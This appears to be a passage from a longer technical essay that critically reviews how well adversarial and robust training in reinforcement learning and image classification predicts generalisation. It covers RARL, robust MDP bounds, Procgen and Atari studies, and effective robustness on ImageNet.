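In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushes them. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers treat an error in their model of a machine as an extra force on the machine. For example, if the floor has more friction than the model assumes, the effect is like a force at the robot's feet that opposes its motion.

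Newton's second law shows how this works for mass. Suppose a simulator contains a block of mass m on a frictionless floor, but the real block has mass m + e. A force F gives the real block an acceleration a, where F = (m + e)a. Rearranging gives

F − e·a = m·a,

so the real block moves just as the simulated one would if an extra force of −e·a acted on it. A policy that copes with every extra force up to a certain size will also cope with every mass error that amounts to a force of that size or less. Pinto and colleagues hypothesise that a policy robust to all disturbances will be robust to differences between training and test conditions, and will therefore generalise well. This is the inference from robustness to generalisation, with a physical argument for Premise 2.

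Nobody can train a robot against every possible force at every moment, so the method trains a second agent, the adversary, to find the harmful ones. At each time step, the original agent (the protagonist) moves the robot's joints while the adversary pushes fixed points on its body. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary pushes the foot. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, it pushes the torso and both feet. Whatever reward the protagonist receives, the adversary receives the negative of it. If μ is the protagonist's policy, ν the adversary's, and R(μ, ν) the protagonist's expected return, the aim of training is

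max over μ of min over ν of R(μ, ν).

Solving this exactly is too expensive, so the training loop alternates between the two agents:

1. Give both policies random initial weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the protagonist for a set number of updates to raise R.
3. Hold the protagonist fixed and train the adversary for a set number of updates to lower R.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes. The designer sets the maximum force. If it is zero, the method reduces to ordinary training, and if it is very large, the protagonist can't do the task at all.

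Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five tasks, with and without an adversary, using the same algorithm (TRPO). They then varied contact friction and the mass of the robot's torso, or of the pendulum in a balancing task. Their graphs show that the policies trained against an adversary generally kept higher returns as mass or friction moved away from the training values. When both changed at once in Hopper and HalfCheetah, the adversarially trained policies did better for most combinations. The researchers left Swimmer out of these tests because changes in mass and friction hardly affected it.

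In Hopper, the adversary pushed the foot during training but the test changed the mass of the torso, so robustness to one kind of disturbance carried over to another. The friction test was closer to the training. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the trained adversary applied forces that counteracted gravity and reduced friction, roughly as a slippery floor would.

The adversarially trained policies may do better partly because they are more competent in general. Averaged over the 50 runs, they also earned more with unchanged physics in all four of the harder tasks. The best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best policy from the other method in HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower in Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). The experiment compares only two training methods, so it doesn't show whether,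 among many agents, those that resist pushes best also cope best with a heavier torso.

### What a worst-case guarantee covers

The formal model behind this work is the robust Markov decision process. It replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible ones. If J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under transition function P, the policy's robust value is

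J_rob(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P),

and the goal is to find the policy with the highest robust value. The guarantee follows from the definition: since the minimum is no larger than any other value in the set, J(π, P) ≥ J_rob(π) for every P in 𝒫. Suppose the set contains every torso mass from 3 to 4 kg and a policy's worst return over that set is 2,000. The policy will then earn at least 2,000 at any mass in that range, including masses it never met in training. At 4.1 kg the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot may fall on its first step.

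Designers usually include in the set all transition probabilities within some distance of those in the training environment. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) over the outcomes x. Suppose an action normally leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1, for an average of 90. With a KL limit of 0.1, the probability of the bad outcome is about 0.26 under the worst distribution in the set, and the average falls to about 74.

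To make the calculation manageable, researchers usually assume that the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, leads to a robust version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ · min over p of E V(s′)].

V(s) is the robust value of state s, s′ is the next state drawn from p, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to the unique solution. A rectangular set can include environments that could not exist, such as one where a robot is heavy when it stands on its left foot and light when it stands on its right. Guarding against them may reduce return for no benefit.

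The guarantee also requires the true minimum, which a trained adversary may not find. The return against any adversary is at least as high as the worst case, so a policy that earns 3,000 against its training adversary may still earn 500 elsewhere in the set. Kim and Sreenath similarly criticise adversarial methods, including that of Pinto and colleagues, for searching a limited family of disturbances when the worst case may lie between the ones they try. Kim and Sreenath's own method replaces the search over distributions with a search for a single number, which controls how much extra weight bad outcomes receive and is estimated by a neural network during training.

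### How much a small change can cost

A guarantee can extend to a new environment if we know how much it differs from a known one. Suppose a fixed policy runs in two environments with the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, and transition functions P and Q. With discount factor γ, every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Suppose also that, for every state and action, the next-state distributions differ by at most δ in total variation, meaning that the probabilities they assign to any set of next states differ by at most δ.

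Let V_P and V_Q be the policy's values in the two environments, and D the largest difference between them in any state. The immediate rewards are the same, so the difference comes from the next state x:

V_P(s) − V_Q(s) = γ E[ Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) V_P(x) + Σ Q(x) (V_P(x) − V_Q(x)) ].

The sum containing P − Q shifts at most δ of probability between states whose values differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so it is no larger than δ/(1 − γ). The other sum is an average of differences that are each at most D. Therefore

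D ≤ γ(δ/(1 − γ) + D), which gives D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. The bound then permits a loss of 9.9 when δ is 0.001 and 99 when δ is 0.01. Just above 0.01, the permitted loss exceeds the highest possible value, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Losses near the bound can occur when δ is small. For example, a robot that earns 1 at every step in training has a value of 100. If each step in the new environment carries a 0.001 chance of dropping it into a hole where it earns nothing, its value falls to 91, a loss of 9. At a chance of 0.01, the robot loses about half its value. The bound allows a loss of 99 in that case, but the actual loss is smaller because the robot can fall into the hole only once. A sharper version of the bound, γδ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))), accounts for this and matches the example exactly.

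The bound is also hard to use in practice because δ must hold for every state and action that can occur, and nobody can check this without access to the environment.

### Deterministic physics

Total variation is a poor measure of changed physics in most simulated robots, because their physics is deterministic. Given a state and an action, the MuJoCo simulator calculates exactly one next state. If gravity becomes one millionth stronger, a falling robot ends the step in a slightly different position. Each environment gives probability 1 to a state that has probability 0 in the other, so the total variation is 1, the largest possible value, and the KL divergence is infinite. Reversing gravity would give the same values.

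Optimal transport distance avoids the problem by measuring how far the next states have moved. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes it as the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. When both environments are deterministic, it is the distance between their two next states.

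A bound based on this distance needs one further assumption, that similar states have similar values. Suppose the policy's value in the training environment changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, and that the two environments' next states are never more than ε apart. The same derivation then gives

D ≤ γLε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, L = 20 and ε = 0.005, the permitted loss is again 9.9. But L can be very large for a walking robot, because when the robot is close to losing its balance, one more degree of tilt may decide whether it keeps earning reward or falls. The guarantee is therefore weakest when small changes in physics matter most to the robot's reward.

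### Robustness from unpredictable actions

Some robustness comes from training that involves no adversary at all. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward. The bonus is the entropy of the policy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it chooses at random. For a single decision, this bonus has the same effect as an opponent who changes the rewards:

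Σ π(a) r(a) + H(π) = min over c of Σ π(a)(r(a) + c(a)), where Σ exp(−c(a)) ≤ 1.

The minimum occurs at c(a) = −log π(a), where the added terms sum to H(π). Maximising reward plus entropy is therefore the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a certain set of reward functions.

With two actions, subtracting the constant log 2 from both sides makes the set easier to picture without changing which policy is best. An opponent who lowers the reward for one action by 0.5 must then raise the reward for the other by at least 1.05. An agent that always takes the action with the lowered reward loses 0.5, while one that takes each action half the time gains reward on average.

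Eysenbach and Levine extended this argument to whole episodes in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They also proved that, with a suitably modified reward, maximum-entropy training raises a lower bound on the worst-case return under some changes to the dynamics. The mathematics of entropy determines which changes the bound covers, so a designer worried about a heavier torso has no assurance that a heavier torso is among them.

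The result complicates comparisons between robust and ordinary algorithms, because many of the ordinary algorithms used as baselines already include an entropy bonus that may make them slightly robust.

### Inside and outside the training range

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested whether success inside a range of physical settings predicts success outside it. They used six tasks. Four were simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and two involved simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each task had two or three adjustable parameters and came in three versions. The default version fixed the parameters, the random version drew them from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. In HalfCheetah, for example, motor power was 0.90 by default, 0.70 to 1.10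 in the random version, and either 0.50 to 0.70 or 1.10 to 1.30 in the extreme version. They picked the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the defaults would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

The researchers compared six algorithms: the standard methods A2C and PPO, each used alone, with EPOpt, and with RL². EPOpt, a robust method, runs a batch of episodes in randomly drawn environments and, after an initial phase, trains only on the 10% with the lowest returns. RL² gives the agent a memory so that it can adapt to its current environment. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes and was tested for 1,000, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment five times.

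The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The table gives the average over the six tasks, with the standard deviation over the five runs. RL² used a recurrent network, and the other algorithms used feed-forward networks, which have no memory.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPOpt-PPO | 85.40 ± 8.05 | 85.15 ± 6.59 | 59.26 ± 5.81 |
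| A2C | 78.14 ± 6.07 | 76.63 ± 1.48 | 63.72 ± 2.08 |
| PPO | 78.22 ± 1.53 | 70.57 ± 6.67 | 48.37 ± 3.21 |
| RL²-A2C | 45.79 ± 6.67 | 46.32 ± 4.71 | 33.54 ± 4.64 |
| RL²-PPO | 22.22 ± 4.46 | 29.93 ± 8.97 | 21.36 ± 4.41 |
| EPOpt-A2C | 2.46 ± 2.86 | 7.68 ± 0.61 | 2.35 ± 1.59 |

EPOpt-PPO was best at interpolation and A2C at extrapolation, so choosing by interpolation score would have picked the second-best algorithm at extrapolation. But the two algorithms' extrapolation scores differ by only 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so the difference could easily be due to variation between runs.

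Packer and colleagues also tried recurrent networks with A2C, PPO and the two versions of EPOpt. Across the resulting ten combinations of algorithm and network, the rank correlation between interpolation and extrapolation is 0.95. But the default score, for which the physics never changes, has a rank correlation of 0.90 with extrapolation, so most of the agreement seems to reflect which combinations learned the tasks. Among the three combinations that interpolate best, the rank correlation with extrapolation is −0.5. This resembles the invented example, in which one very poor agent produced a high overall correlation.

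The scores for individual tasks are more encouraging:

| Task | A2C, interpolation | EPOpt-PPO, interpolation | A2C, extrapolation | EPOpt-PPO, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100.00 | 99.46 | 93.63 | 73.58 |
| MountainCar | 84.10 | 84.86 | 89.72 | 87.42 |
| Acrobot | 72.88 | 69.20 | 66.56 | 65.05 |
| Pendulum | 99.86 | 77.34 | 90.27 | 54.72 |
| HalfCheetah | 91.96 | 99.28 | 40.54 | 53.41 |
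| Hopper | 11.00 | 80.78 | 1.63 | 21.39 |

In five of the six tasks, the algorithm that was better at interpolation was also better at extrapolation. The exception is MountainCar, where the differences are small. The ranking by overall average reverses between interpolation and extrapolation mainly because EPOpt-PPO's 70-point lead in Hopper shrinks to 20 points on extrapolation, where both algorithms do badly. In Pendulum, EPOpt-PPO's large standard deviation of 38.85 on interpolation is about what would result if four runs scored 97% and the fifth failed completely.

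Interpolation scores were a much better guide to the ranking of the algorithms under extrapolation than to how well each one performed. In HalfCheetah, EPOpt-PPO succeeded 99% of the time inside the range but had an extrapolation score of only 53. Settings further from the defaults were also not always harder. In MountainCar, A2C did better outside the range than inside it, apparently because many of the extreme settings gave the car a stronger push and made the hill easier to climb.

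The extrapolation score is hard to interpret because it combines agents with different training. It is the geometric mean of three success rates: default training with random testing, default training with extreme testing, and random training with extreme testing. Rates of 90%, 30% and 60% give the same score, 54.5, as rates of 60%, 45% and 60%. Only the third rate comes from the agents used for the interpolation score, which were trained on the random version. Combining the rates may also understate what EPOpt can do, because when every training episode has the same physics, EPOpt can concentrate only on episodes that happened to go badly, not on difficult environments. A direct test would compare the same agents' success inside and outside the random range for each algorithm.

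According to the abstract, standard algorithms "generalize better than specialized schemes". The table supports this for RL² and for EPOpt with A2C, but not for EPOpt with PPO, which beat plain PPO on all three scores and had the highest interpolation score. EPOpt with A2C succeeded only 2.46% of the time even with default physics, so its low scores elsewhere reflect a failure to train more than a failure to generalise. The paper's conclusion is more careful and includes the finding that EPOpt outperformed PPO with the feed-forward network, particularly in tasks with continuous actions.

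### Isolated and combined changes in 2026

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implements 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones and tests them under 273 perturbation settings. Its main comparison covers 14 of the robust algorithms and all six standard ones, with five training seeds and 20 test episodes per condition. It converts returns to a common scale, on which 0 is typically the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or another reference.

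The main comparison sorts 220 settings into four levels of severity. For three walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, body shape or motor strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the most severe by 0.6 or 1.4. Robust methods outscored standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups did worse as the changes grew.

A shrinking advantage is to be expected if training protects an agent mainly against changes like those it met. The library's main domain-randomisation method, DR-SAC, trained these robots with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. Only the mildest tests fall within that range, and they lie at its edges. The library's version of Pinto and colleagues' method is similarly limited because its adversary pushes Hopper's foot with a force of 5 newtons. A 40% increase in gravity adds about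 14 newtons to the weight of a 3.53 kg torso, the mass that Pinto and colleagues used. These limits are a problem for Premise 3, which requires the perturbations to be at least as strong as the differences the agent will meet.

Some of the advantage also comes from the algorithms that the robust methods extend. Methods that train in perturbed environments scored 9.6 points above the average of the standard algorithms, but only 6.6 above the algorithm each one extends. For methods that learn from fixed data with a generative model of the environment, the lead fell from 9.8 points to 2.5, and the 95% interval for the smaller lead includes zero.

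Chen and colleagues tested methods on Hopper under 22 separate disturbances, including noisy observations, altered actions, changed physics and delays. DR-SAC, which trains on varied physics, did best among the methods that learn by interacting with the environment, both under changed physics and when actions arrived late. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters observations, did best when observations were disturbed and also when actions were. Robustness to one kind of change can therefore carry over to another, but the kind of disturbance used in training does not reliably predict where it will. ATLA-SA-PPO's lead may also partly reflect longer training, since it trained for about five million steps and ordinary PPO for two million.

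Combining changes did much more damage. Chen and colleagues took settings from two earlier projects that transferred policies to physical robots, and applied them to what they considered the strongest method trained by interaction (ATLA-SA-PPO) and the strongest trained on fixed data (RORL). In Hopper, the settings included changes in friction, mass and motor strength, pushes to the torso, noisy joint forces, and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds before each action. Changed physics did the most harm, and delay alone lowered the score by about two-thirds. In a task that involved pushing an object, moving the goal lowered the score by about a quarter. In both tasks, the combination was worse than any of its parts and left both methods with less than half their normal score.

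A high success rate can also hide a problem it doesn't measure. In another of the library's tests, a simulated arm opened a drawer under physical conditions outside its training range. A domain-randomisation method and SPiDR-PPO, which is also designed to respect safety limits, both opened the drawer about 99.6% of the time. SPiDR-PPO kept the strain on the joints within the allowed limit in 84% of episodes, while the domain-randomisation method did so in none. Premise 4 requires equal success rates to mean equal success, which was not the case here if the task includes not wearing out the arm.

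### Inherited tests

With so many possible disturbances, researchers can easily choose ones that suit their method. Herremans and colleagues limited this freedom by copying the changes in torso mass and friction that Pinto and colleagues had used nine years earlier. They say they did this to avoid cherry-picking.

The method adds robustness after training, without retraining any network. Before each action, it simulates possible futures with the agent's learned model, which predicts the next state, and shifts every predicted state a short distance in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. It then picks actions that still do well in these simulations. The simulation stops early if the predictions of several learned models differ too much, since they are then unreliable. In Hopper, the agent lost less return with this method than without it when mass, friction or both changed.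 Planning with unaltered predictions often brought no such benefit, so the shifts seem to account for much of the improvement.

Reusing old tests makes results easier to compare but still leaves researchers some choices. For their second task, a robot arm called Reacher, Herremans and colleagues had to choose different changes, and they varied the damping and gear ratio of the joints. They also tuned their method by hand until it gained no more robustness. If they measured that robustness under the same changes in mass and friction, they fitted the settings to the test, even though they did not choose the test to suit the method.

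A reused test also keeps its original limits. Pinto and colleagues had a reason to vary friction, which simulators often model poorly, but neither they nor later researchers chose mass and friction from a list of what goes wrong when a robot leaves its training environment. If researchers reuse the same two changes for years, they will tend to keep the methods that handle those changes well. Progress on these tests doesn't show that a robot can cope with delayed actions, which reduced Hopper's performance in RobustRLlib far more than many researchers would guess from tests of mass and friction alone.

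## Adversarial and natural image changes in Atari

Changing the image in an Atari game affects only what the agent sees, not the underlying game state, whereas a heavier torso or a slippery floor changes what happens when a robot acts. Researchers have tested both adversarial changes, which are tiny and computed to mislead a particular agent, and natural ones, such as a brighter or slightly rotated screen. An agent that has learned what matters on the screen should cope with both, so robustness to adversarial changes ought to predict robustness to natural ones.

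### Norm-bounded perturbations

Let s be the pixels of a screen, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and let δ be a list of changes to them. A perturbation is norm-bounded if the size of δ, as measured by some norm, is at most a small number ε. A common choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 1/255, each pixel can become at most one level brighter or darker out of 255, which a person would not notice.

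An adversary can still do great damage with such changes because it alters every pixel in the direction that most favours a bad action. Suppose a screen has 84 × 84 pixels, and changing any one of them by its full range would shift the difference between two actions' values by 0.05. Moving each pixel by 1/255 in a random direction would typically shift the difference by only about 0.016 in total, because the individual shifts mostly cancel. An adversary could choose the directions so that the shifts add up to about 1.4. An agent's performance under random noise of the same strength is therefore a poor guide to its performance under attack.

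Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, put this adversary into a Markov decision process. In each state s, it may show the agent any image ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The value of a policy π under the strongest adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) E[r + γV(s′)].

The minimum is over what the agent sees, whereas in the robust Bellman equation for changed physics it was over what happens next. As a result, the best policy may have to choose its actions at random, and sometimes no single policy is best in every state.

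Zhang and colleagues also proved that the adversary can lower a policy's value by at most αD. Here D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true image and for any permitted substitute, and α is 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is about 19,800 and the highest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once D exceeds about 0.005. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the agent loses nothing if no permitted perturbation changes its action.

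That is still a useful target for training. SA-DDQN, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on a refinement of DQN, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. If a* is the action with the highest estimated value Q in the true image, the penalty is

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c ).

The inner part is the largest lead that any other action can have over a* in any permitted image. Training reduces this lead until a* is ahead of every other action by at least c throughout B(s), after which the penalty stops falling.

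*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which avoids searching for the worst image. RADIAL starts with an interval for each pixel, from s − ε to s + ε, and calculates the interval of outputs each layer of the network could produce. For example, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ from two pixels can change by at most 5ε. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for the value of every action.

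Suppose the agent assigns a value of 10 to "up" and 6 to "down", with limits of 8 to 12 and 4 to 8. The upper limit for "down" equals the lower limit for "up". RADIAL also requires a margin of half the difference between the two values, here 2, so the overlap is 8 − 8 + 2 = 2. It multiplies this overlap by the difference in value, 4, for a penalty of 8. This multiplication keeps the penalty small for confusing two actions that are about equally good. If the limits narrowed to 9 to 11 and 5 to 7, the penalty would be zero.

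### What a certificate covers

Limits of this kind can also certify a trained agent's choice of action in an image, meaning they prove that no perturbation of size ε or less will change it. They do so when the lower limit for one action exceeds the upper limits for all the others. If the game is deterministic and every frame of an episode is certified, the episode will play out exactly as it would have without the attack.

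However, a certificate doesn't show that the certified action is good. An agent that always moves left meets the condition for a certificate for every image and every ε. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that the action can change, because the intervals are often wider than the range of values the network can produce.

More importantly for generalisation, a certificate applies only to the image it was computed for. Methods like RADIAL are often called "certified defences", but Oikarinen and colleagues consider the term misleading because such training can't supply certificates for unseen data. They did report that RADIAL agents kept high rewards on unseen Procgen levels under attacks of size 5/255. This shows that resistance to attack can carry over to new levels, but not that resistant agents play new levels better.

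A certificate also does not cover larger changes, and many changes that look trivial to a person are very large in ℓ∞ norm. If a white ball on a black background moves one pixel to the right, the pixels at its edges change from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is 255 times the limit when ε is 1/255. A rotation of one or two degrees has the same effect along every sharp edge. Oikarinen and colleagues note that their framework could extend to rotations and brightness changes, but the agents described here trained against norm-bounded perturbations.

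### Certified agents under ordinary image changes

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents under six ordinary changes: brightness and contrast together, blur, rotation, shifting, a change of perspective, and the artefacts that image compression leaves behind. None of them requires any knowledge of the agent. The measure is the impact,

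I = (S_clean − S_changed) / (S_clean − S_min),

where S_clean is the agent's score on the normal screen, S_changed its score on the altered one, and S_min the lowest score in the game. An impact of 0 means no loss and an impact of 1 means total collapse.

The first experiment used agents with ordinary training in five games. Rotations of 1.4 to 5 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels, which an attacker can apply without optimising anything, ruined most agents' performance. In 24 of the 30 combinations of game and change, the natural change had a larger impact than an optimised adversarial attack, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. In 27 of the 30, the altered screen was closer to the original than the attacked screen was, on a measure designed to match human judgements of similarity.

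Korkmaz then applied the same settings to SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents in two of the games. These are the impacts:

| Change | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | BankHeist, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
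| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust agents than adversarial training. The impact is above 0.95 in 32 of the 36 entries, so the agents fail too often for the table to rank them. The four lower impacts all belong to SA-DDQN or RADIAL, both adversarially trained. Under blur in BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost almost no performance, while the ordinary agent lost nearly all of it.

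The stronger evidence comes from sweeps in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Adding between 3.1 and 20 levels of brightness, out of 255, made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost totally but barely affected the ordinary one. The comparison is more informative at these mild settings than in the table, where brightness changed by 40 levels, contrast changed too, and all the agents did badly. The ranking depends on the strength of the change, which is a good reason to report a whole curve, or the area under it, instead of a single setting.

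The finding that resistance to norm-bounded attacks does not carry over to rotation, shifting or perspective changes is well supported, at least in these two games, because SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents collapsed as completely as ordinary ones. It is less certain that adversarial training makes agents worse, since the evidence comes mainly from the sweeps and the blur result is a clear exception. Two games are also a narrow basis for a claim about adversarial training in general.

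As with the loss from noise in the ball-throwing task, the impact can be low even when the score on the altered screen is also low. The table lists only impacts, not scores, so it does not show where this happens.

Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects agents against changes in an image's fine detail but makes them more vulnerable to changes in its broad pattern of light and dark. An analysis of the images shows that the disturbances do affect different spatial frequencies. But blur and compression both remove fine detail, and in BankHeist SA-DDQN withstood blur while its performance collapsed under compression, so spatial frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

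### Insensitivity to style and scores on new levels

Brightness and rotation tests still use the game the agent trained on. Two Procgen studies measure generalisation more directly. Both trained agents to ignore image features that should not matter, then tested them on held-out levels.

*Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman and Xue, 2023) describes ARPO, a method that redraws the agent's observations in a different style. ARPO first sorts the observations into three clusters by visual appearance, using a network pre-trained on photographs. A second network, the generator, learns to translate images from one cluster's style into another's. It is trained to change the agent's action probabilities while keeping each image translatable back into the original, to preserve its content. The agent learns to earn reward while keeping its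 action probabilities the same for both versions of an image.

Rahman and Xue trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, with three training runs per game, and tested them on the full range of levels. They report that ARPO generalises better than the baselines in many games. By average test return, ARPO beat both baselines in five games and trailed plain PPO in nine. In Miner it scored 6.45 to PPO's 5.95, but in BossFight it scored 2.88 to PPO's 6.40.

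The training scores make it harder to attribute ARPO's successes to insensitivity to style. In all seven games where ARPO beat PPO on new levels, it also beat PPO on the training levels. ARPO's gap between training and test return was smaller than PPO's in only two of the 16 games, although Rahman and Xue say ARPO reduces this gap. Where ARPO helped, it seems mostly to have helped agents learn the game. ARPO also beat PPO in a walking task with new background videos at test time, although results varied a lot between runs. That task is the most favourable case for Premise 2, because the change was in the style of the background.

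Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, obtained larger gains without altering any images. They trained two agents side by side. Each has an encoder, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a policy network, which turns the representation into action probabilities. Training works as follows:

1. Agent 1 passes its observations through both encoders, which produces two representations of each image.
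2. It measures how much its own action probabilities differ between the two representations (D_own), and how much agent 2's differ (D_other).
3. It adjusts itself and agent 2's encoder to earn more reward while lowering D_own − D_other. Agent 2's policy network stays fixed during this step.
4. Agent 2 does the same with the roles reversed.

Each agent is therefore trained to be insensitive to how the other encodes an image, while exploiting whatever the other is sensitive to. Xie and Zhang trained on 500 levels of each of eight hard Procgen games. Averaged over training, the return on the full range of levels was about 5.5 for the two agents and 2.9 for plain PPO. The first of the two agents did better than PPO in six games, but BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of its average gain. Returns on the training levels also rose, so part of the gain may again be general competence. Averaging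 over training also favours agents that learn quickly, whatever their final return.

### A lower bound and what it assumes

Xie and Zhang also offer a mathematical argument that robustness to irrelevant features improves generalisation. Let η(π) be a policy's expected return on the training levels and ζ(π) its expected return on all levels. Let M be the probability that a level drawn from the full distribution is one of the training levels, and r_max the largest size of any reward. Then

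ζ(π) ≥ η(π) − 2r_max(1 − M)/(1 − γ).

The bound assumes that the training levels come from the same distribution as the rest, with the same relative frequencies, so it does not cover a shift to a different kind of level. It also assumes nothing about how similar the levels are, which makes it very weak. Suppose a game has 100,000 equally likely levels and the agent trains on 500 of them, so that M is 0.005. Returns lie between −r_max/(1 − γ) and r_max/(1 − γ), so they can differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ), and the bound allows a loss of 99.5% of that maximum. An agent that had only memorised the 500 levels would satisfy it.

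Robustness enters through a second bound, on the training return after an update from an old policy π to a new one π̃:

η(π̃) ≥ L − C(√D₁ + √D₂ + √D₃)².

L estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's experience, C is a positive constant, and D₁ measures how far the new policy differs from the old. D₂ and D₃ measure how much the action probabilities of the old and new policies vary between two levels that show the same underlying situation with a different appearance. Smaller values of D₂ and D₃ raise the right-hand side. Since a higher training return also raises the first bound, Xie and Zhang conclude that robustness to appearance helps generalisation.

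The proof starts from the bound η(π̃) ≥ L − C·D₁, which has no robustness terms, and then loosens it by adding D₂ and D₃. Making these terms small can at best recover the original bound. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that robustness to appearance raises the return, and the support for this idea comes from the experiments.

The argument also requires that each image can be separated into a situation that matters and an appearance that doesn't. In norm-bounded training, the designer sets this separation by choosing ε. In ARPO, clustering sets it, and the generator changed the texture of some essential objects along with the background. Xie and Zhang object that the clusters build in human assumptions, such as how many styles there are, and argue that the reward should determine what matters. In their example, an agent crosses a maze that contains a red zone. The zone's position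 matters if the agent loses a point for entering it; otherwise, the agent can ignore it.

But the agent receives rewards only from the training levels. If red zones are harmless in training but lose the agent a point in new levels, an agent that has learned to ignore them will walk into them. Training for insensitivity would then lower the score on new levels while raising every measure of robustness to changes in the red zones. Such training helps only if what is irrelevant in training stays irrelevant elsewhere, which is another form of Premise 2. Changes to a game's rules can violate that condition even when the screen looks much the same.

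### Effective robustness in image classification

Image classifiers face a simpler version of the problem, since a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. Researchers can also easily test hundreds of existing models, which gives them enough data to check a proxy by correlation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) evaluated 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, made by altering existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations. Others were natural, such as ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

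The new photographs were harder for every standard model, but accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. A model could therefore look robust simply because it was a better classifier. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model that scores x on the standard test. They estimated β from 78 models with no special robustness training. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If standard models with those starting accuracies typically reach 68% and 80%, the first has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −4, although the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

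A model can have positive effective robustness and still be a poor choice. One test uses sets of nearly identical video frames and scores each model on its worst frame in each set. On one such dataset, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained versions of one common architecture were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same architecture without adversarial training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and say a useful method should improve both measures.

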